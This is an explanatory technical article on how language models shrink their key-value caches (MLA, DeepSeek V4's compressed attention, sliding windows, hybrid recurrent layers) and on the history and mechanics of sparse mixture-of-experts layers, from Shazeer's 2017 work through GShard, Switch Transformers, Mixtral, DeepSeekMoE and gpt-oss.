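MLA, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, instead compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, stores only that vector, and rebuilds the separate keys and values from it when the model needs them. The rebuilding takes an extra matrix multiplication, so MLA does more arithmetic but moves less data to and from memory. Tencent's Hy4, which has 78 MLA layers, needs 93 KiB per token by Raschka's estimate, or about 1.2 KiB per layer. The 33-billion-parameter GQA model needs 4 KiB per layer and would need 0.5 KiB with MQA.

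Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's experiments for V2, GQA performed worse than MHA and MLA performed slightly better than MHA, which is probably why the company chose MLA for V2 and V3. The GQA result conflicts with Google's and Meta's, perhaps partly because Google's GQA model had started out with MHA. DeepSeek was also testing its own invention, MLA. Raschka regrets that the comparison did not show how much cache MLA and GQA each used per token. Without those figures, it's hard to tell which gives better results for the same amount of memory.

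DeepSeek returned to MQA in its next major design, the V4 models of 2026. MLA shortens what the model stores for each token, but V4 also merges neighbouring tokens, so the cache has fewer entries. Its layers alternate between two methods. Compressed sparse attention merges small groups of tokens and lets each query read only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens at a time and lets each query read all the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words tend to matter most.

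In both methods, all heads share one set of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this step "Shared Key-Value MQA" and cites Shazeer's 2019 paper for it, but V4 also uses the same vector as both key and value, which Shazeer's method does not. Raschka instead counts the V4 models under MLA. The two descriptions are compatible because MLA also stores one vector per token for all heads. However, MLA rebuilds separate keys and values for each head, while the heads in V4 use the shared vector directly.

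For a text of one million tokens, the V4 cache is about 2 per cent of the size of a typical GQA cache with eight sets of keys and values. Storing most of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the V4 cache, so sharing and merging account for only part of the reduction. The effect of the new attention layers on quality is uncertain. DeepSeek reported strong results for V4 as a whole, but Raschka notes that the paper contains no experiment that separates this effect from those of better data and other changes.

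Merging tokens is also an older idea. Shazeer's 2019 paper lists it as another way to reduce the n/d term and cites several earlier papers, including one from 2018 on generating Wikipedia articles that he wrote with Peter Liu and others. He presented MQA as compatible with such methods, and V4 combines them.

DeepSeek reduced the cache again in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three savings that multiply: smaller entries, fewer entries for a given length of text, and fewer layers with entries of their own. GQA and MLA only make the entries smaller. The new model uses all three savings by letting many layers reuse an earlier layer's compressed cache, which it stores in about 4 bits per number. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. At that size, one million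 tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. Raschka's gallery gives 3.125 KiB per token for the same cache because his figures assume 16-bit numbers, so low precision alone accounts for a factor of about 3.6.

### Replacing most attention layers

Models can also save memory by having fewer attention layers that look back over the whole text. In 46 of the 138 models in Raschka's count, some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Gemma 3, for example, has five such layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every layer that covers the whole text. Shazeer had also tried windows in his 2019 translation test. A window of 32 tokens cut the decoder's time from 46 to 23 microseconds with MHA, but only from 3.8 to 3.3 with MQA, which had already shrunk the cache.

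Hybrid attention goes further and replaces most attention layers with a modern kind of recurrent layer. These layers keep a running summary of the text in a fixed-size state, so they need no growing cache. Raschka, in *Hybrid attention*, gives Qwen3-Next as an example. Its 48 layers repeat a pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer, so only 12 have a KV cache. Ling 2.5 has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has only 6 attention layers out of 52, though 23 of the others are mixture-of-experts layers, which don't need a cache anyway.

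The drawback is that a fixed state can't preserve every earlier token separately, so the model has to select what to keep as it processes the text. The remaining attention layers partly compensate by giving it direct access to individual tokens. Raschka warns that published speed comparisons cover whole systems. Ling's developers, for instance, report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figure doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contribute.

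Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes hybrids as a research trend that seems to be catching on everywhere at once. In Raschka's count, 32 of the 138 models, or 23 per cent, contain recurrent layers of this kind. Twenty of them use GQA or a close relative in their remaining attention layers, and 10 use MLA.

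## Sparse mixture-of-experts layers

A sparse mixture of experts (MoE) lets a model have many more weights without much more arithmetic per token, whereas multi-query attention shrinks the KV cache.

The idea of dividing work among experts is much older than the transformer. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 1991. Their whole model was a mixture of several networks, with a gating network that learned how much weight to give each network's output. In 2013, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever put two mixtures inside one deep network, each with its own gating network. They mentioned only in their conclusion that skipping some experts might reduce computation.

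In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) turned that suggestion into a working layer. The layer can contain thousands of experts but runs only a few at a time, selecting them afresh at every position in the text. Shazeer had six co-authors, including Hinton, and a note on the first page lists Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz as equally major contributors.

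### How the layer works

The experts are feed-forward networks of the same shape, each with its own weights. For a token's vector x, the layer computes

y = G(x)₁E₁(x) + G(x)₂E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙEₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. Most of these weights are exactly zero, and the layer saves computation by not running those experts at all. It proceeds in five steps:

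1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It adds random noise to each score. A second learned matrix sets the size of the noise.
3. It keeps the k highest scores and replaces the others with minus infinity.
4. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and minus infinity becomes zero.
5. The layer runs the k chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

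Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, k is 2, and the noise is zero. The router keeps the first two experts. The first expert's weight is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and the second's is 0.27. The layer doesn't run the other two. Without the third step, the weights would be 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and all four experts would have to run, though two of them would have very little effect on the output. With noise, the third expert sometimes scores higher than the second and is trained on the token.

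### Keeping all the experts in use

Without a constraint, a router tends to send almost every input to the same few experts. Those experts get more training, so they improve faster, and the router then selects them even more often. Eigen's team had also seen this and limited the imbalance with a hard constraint early in training. Shazeer and colleagues instead added two penalties to the training loss.

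The first penalty is based on each expert's importance, the sum of the weights it receives over a batch of tokens. This penalty grows with the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' importance divided by the mean. But experts with equal importance can still have very unequal workloads, because one may get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The second penalty therefore applies the same formula to the number of tokens each expert receives.

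A count of tokens changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for training. The noise solves this problem because the penalty can use each expert's probability of being chosen, which changes smoothly with the router's weights. In the example above, the third expert has a score of 0 and needs a score above 1 to be chosen. If its noise has a standard deviation of 1, this happens 16 per cent of the time, so the penalty counts the expert as receiving 0.16 of a token.

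In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load without the penalties, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. With both penalties at a moderate strength, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average and perplexity fell to 35.6. Either penalty alone gave nearly the same perplexity as both together, so adding the second mainly helps to spread the work evenly across chips.

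Even when tokens are spread evenly across experts, each expert receives few of them per batch. If a batch has b tokens and each goes to k of n experts, an expert receives about kb/n tokens. With 1,024 tokens, 256 experts and k = 4, that is 16, so the chip loads an expert's weights for little arithmetic. Shazeer and colleagues had many devices process different batches synchronously and combined the tokens sent to each expert. With sixteen devices, each expert in this example would receive 256 tokens.

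Pooling requires sending token vectors over the network, which is far slower than a chip's arithmetic. For an expert with one hidden layer, the ratio of computation to data sent is about equal to the layer's width. A GPU might do thousands of operations in the time it takes to send one number, so the team gave its experts hidden layers with thousands of units.

### What the 2017 experiments found

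The team put its MoE layer between two LSTM layers. It compared MoE models with baselines that did roughly the same amount of computation per word, using a benchmark of about 829 million words of news. Each MoE model ran four experts at a time. The model with 4,096 experts had 24 per cent lower perplexity than the baselines. A model with only four experts, all always active, did no better than the baselines, so the gain came from the extra capacity rather than the layer's form.

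Shazeer and his colleagues also compared three large MoE models with the best published result, from an LSTM with 151 million parameters outside its input and output layers. The MoE model that used the least computation had 4.3 billion such parameters. After ten passes through the data, it reached a perplexity of 34.1, against 34.7 for the LSTM, with 6 per cent of the computation per word. That figure leaves out the output layer, and the MoE model also used its GPUs less efficiently, but its training still took only about an eighth as many GPU-hours. The LSTM reached 30.6 after 100 passes. Only the MoE model that used the most computation beat that, reaching 28.0 after ten passes, and it needed almost as much computation per word as the LSTM.

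On 100 billion words of news, adding experts lowered perplexity until the model had 65,536 of them, when it was 39 per cent below the baseline's. Perplexity rose again at 131,072 experts, and the team suspected that too much sparsity was the cause. The gains were also smaller when the model was trained on a tenth of the data, as one would expect if extra weights mainly store information from the training data.

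### Experts in the transformer

Mesh TensorFlow, the library that Shazeer helped write, brought MoE layers into the transformer in 2018, but without any language results. In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and seven colleagues, including Shazeer, reported results for translation from 100 languages into English. They replaced every other feed-forward layer with an MoE layer and built software that automatically splits a model across chips, using a few annotations from the programmer.

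GShard always sends a token to its best expert, and sends it to the second-best with a probability of twice that expert's weight. In the earlier example, the second expert's weight of 0.27 would give it a 54 per cent chance. Each expert can accept only a fixed number of tokens. If both of a token's experts are full, its vector skips the layer unchanged.

The largest model had 600 billion parameters and took four days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU AI chips, or 22 core-years. The team's best dense model, which uses all of its 2.3 billion parameters for every token, took 235.5 core-years and translated less well. Sparsity doesn't account for all of this tenfold difference, because the dense model was also trained with different software. In a cleaner comparison, among the MoE models alone, going from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, a factor of 16, increased the core-years needed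 by a factor of only 3.6.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the router by sending each token to a single expert. Shazeer et al. (2017) had assumed that a router must send each token to at least two experts to learn. In their formula, softmax comes after the selection, so a single expert would have a weight of 1 whatever its score, and the router would get no gradient. The Switch router applies softmax to all the scores before selecting, so the selected expert's weight, 0.64 in the example, still depends on the scores.

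One penalty also replaced two:

loss = α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even split, the part after α equals 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, it equals 4. The penalty's gradient comes only through Pᵢ, because fᵢ is calculated by counting tokens and has no gradient. With α at 0.01, the penalty balanced the load without disturbing the main task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still describes a penalty of this form as a standard remedy.

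In pretraining, a Switch model with 64 experts reached the quality of the dense T5-Base in one seventh of the time on the same 32 TPU cores. It also reached a given quality 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, although T5-Large does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. The largest Switch model, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, matched the perplexity of T5-XXL four times as fast.

The evidence for sending each token to one expert rather than two is mixed. When each expert had room for only the average load, the Switch model, which uses one expert per token, reached a target perplexity in 62.8 hours, compared with 80.1 for a model using two. When experts had room for twice the average load, the two-expert model was faster, taking 68.7 hours compared with 72.8 for Switch. Later developers mostly went back to using several experts per token.

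Lower perplexity did not always lead to better results on other tasks either. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 87.7 on SQuAD, while a 395-billion-parameter Switch model with similar perplexity scored 89.6. The smaller model did about seven times as much arithmetic per text. Fedus and colleagues also found that, partway through training, the smaller model had improved more on factual questions than on reasoning. Idle weights seem to help a model store facts but do little to make up for less computation.

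### Smaller experts and a lighter touch on the router

Other laboratories developed the layer further. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, replaces every feed-forward layer with eight experts and uses two per token. It matched or beat the dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with about a fifth of the active parameters. The two models had different training data, so the result can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

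Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, and found almost the same distribution of experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style preprints. Routing depended more on form than on subject, so "expert" is a misleading name, at least in this model. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and always did so with indentation.

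In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that having only 8 or 16 experts forces each one to cover unrelated material. They split every expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which leaves the number of weights and the computation unchanged. Choosing 8 of 64 experts instead of 2 of 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. They also added shared experts, which every token uses, so that the others need not all learn the same common knowledge. They credit an earlier version of that idea to Samyam Rajbhandari and others.

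The experiments support the design, though the number of combinations alone is weak evidence for it. A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters performed as well as a GShard-style model with 1.5 times the expert weights and computation. A version with 16 billion parameters matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40 per cent of the computation. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, so this comparison is fairer than the one between Mixtral and Llama.

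DeepSeek then replaced the balancing penalty, which, when strong, pulls the router away from the choices that would best predict the text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score only when selecting experts. After each training step, the bias goes down a little if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underused.

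Suppose the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the router picks two experts. If the second expert has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.06, while the third has a bias of +0.06, their adjusted scores are 0.54 and 0.56, so the router picks the third along with the first. The third expert's weight still comes from the original scores and is 0.5/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.38. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method gave better balance and performance than a penalty.

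DeepSeek (2024) used it at far larger scale in its V3 model, and kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The V4 models do the same. Their first few blocks use a fixed formula to assign experts based on which token is being processed, instead of learning the routing (*DeepSeek-V4*).

### Which models are sparse

The table compares the total number of parameters in each model with the number it uses for one token. Mixtral's figures, calculated from its published dimensions, are 46.7 billion and 12.9 billion. The total is less than the 56 billion its full name, Mixtral 8x7B, suggests because the eight experts share the attention layers.

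| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |

V4-Pro has 34 times as many parameters as Mixtral but uses less than four times as many per token.

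Meta kept its Llama models dense for longer, until Llama 4 in April 2025. In 2021, Fedus and colleagues had blamed the slow uptake of sparse models on their complexity, training problems and communication overhead, and on the success of simply making dense models bigger. Google still offers both kinds. According to *Gemma 4* (2026), a set of notes on Google's model card, the open Gemma 4 family includes an MoE model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and a dense one with 30.7 billion.

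Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse MoE transformer in February 2024, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describe later generations the same way. Both cite eight works on MoE, three of which Shazeer co-wrote, including the 2017 paper. They confirm that Google's main models use the kind of layer he helped develop, though the citations are not independent recognition, since he was leading Gemini by then. Neither document gives the number of parameters or experts. Both attribute part of the improvement over earlier models to changes in the architecture, but neither specifies which changes or how much they helped.

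OpenAI has disclosed more about its open models than its closed ones. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts in each block and the smaller one has 32, and both use four per token. As in the 2017 layer, softmax applies only to the chosen experts. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the architecture. The gpt-oss models show that OpenAI can build good sparse models, so its closed ones are probably sparse too.

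### What sparsity costs

An idle expert still takes up memory, because the next token may need it. Mixtral computes with 13 billion parameters per token but must keep 47 billion in memory. In gpt-oss-120b, about 98 per cent of the parameters are in the MoE layers. OpenAI stores these weights in 4.25 bits each instead of the usual 16, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. DeepSeek also uses 4-bit numbers for V4's experts.

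Another way to save memory is to train a small dense model to imitate a large sparse one. When Fedus and colleagues did this with a 3.8-billion-parameter Switch model and a 223-million-parameter dense model, the dense model kept only about 30 per cent of the sparse model's quality gain.

When a model serves many users, sparsity also cuts memory traffic by a smaller proportion than it cuts the parameters used per token. For one user, Mixtral reads two of its eight experts per layer for each token. With 16 users whose tokens choose experts evenly and independently, the chance that a given expert is idle is 0.75¹⁶, or 1 per cent, so the chip reads nearly all eight. Each expert then handles four tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would use its weights for all 16. The remedy for this shrinking-batch problem is still to serve more users together.

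Very large models spread their experts over many machines, so each token's vector has to be sent to the machines that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek scheduled V3's training so that most of this communication happened while the chips were calculating. It also limited how many machines one token's experts could be on. For V4, DeepSeek redesigned how the work is divided and then removed that limit. V4 uses a single program that overlaps calculation, communication and memory access.

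Training is harder too, since a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different expert. Lepikhin's team had used 32-bit numbers throughout to keep GShard stable. A Switch model trained entirely in a faster 16-bit format failed, but using 32 bits for the router alone fixed it with almost no loss of speed. The 395-billion-parameter Switch model was still sometimes unstable, but the 1.6-trillion-parameter one was not, so instability seems to depend on more than the number of experts. DeepSeek reported no unrecoverable jumps in V3's loss, but V4 had the sudden jumps that led the company to clamp its SwiGLU layers.
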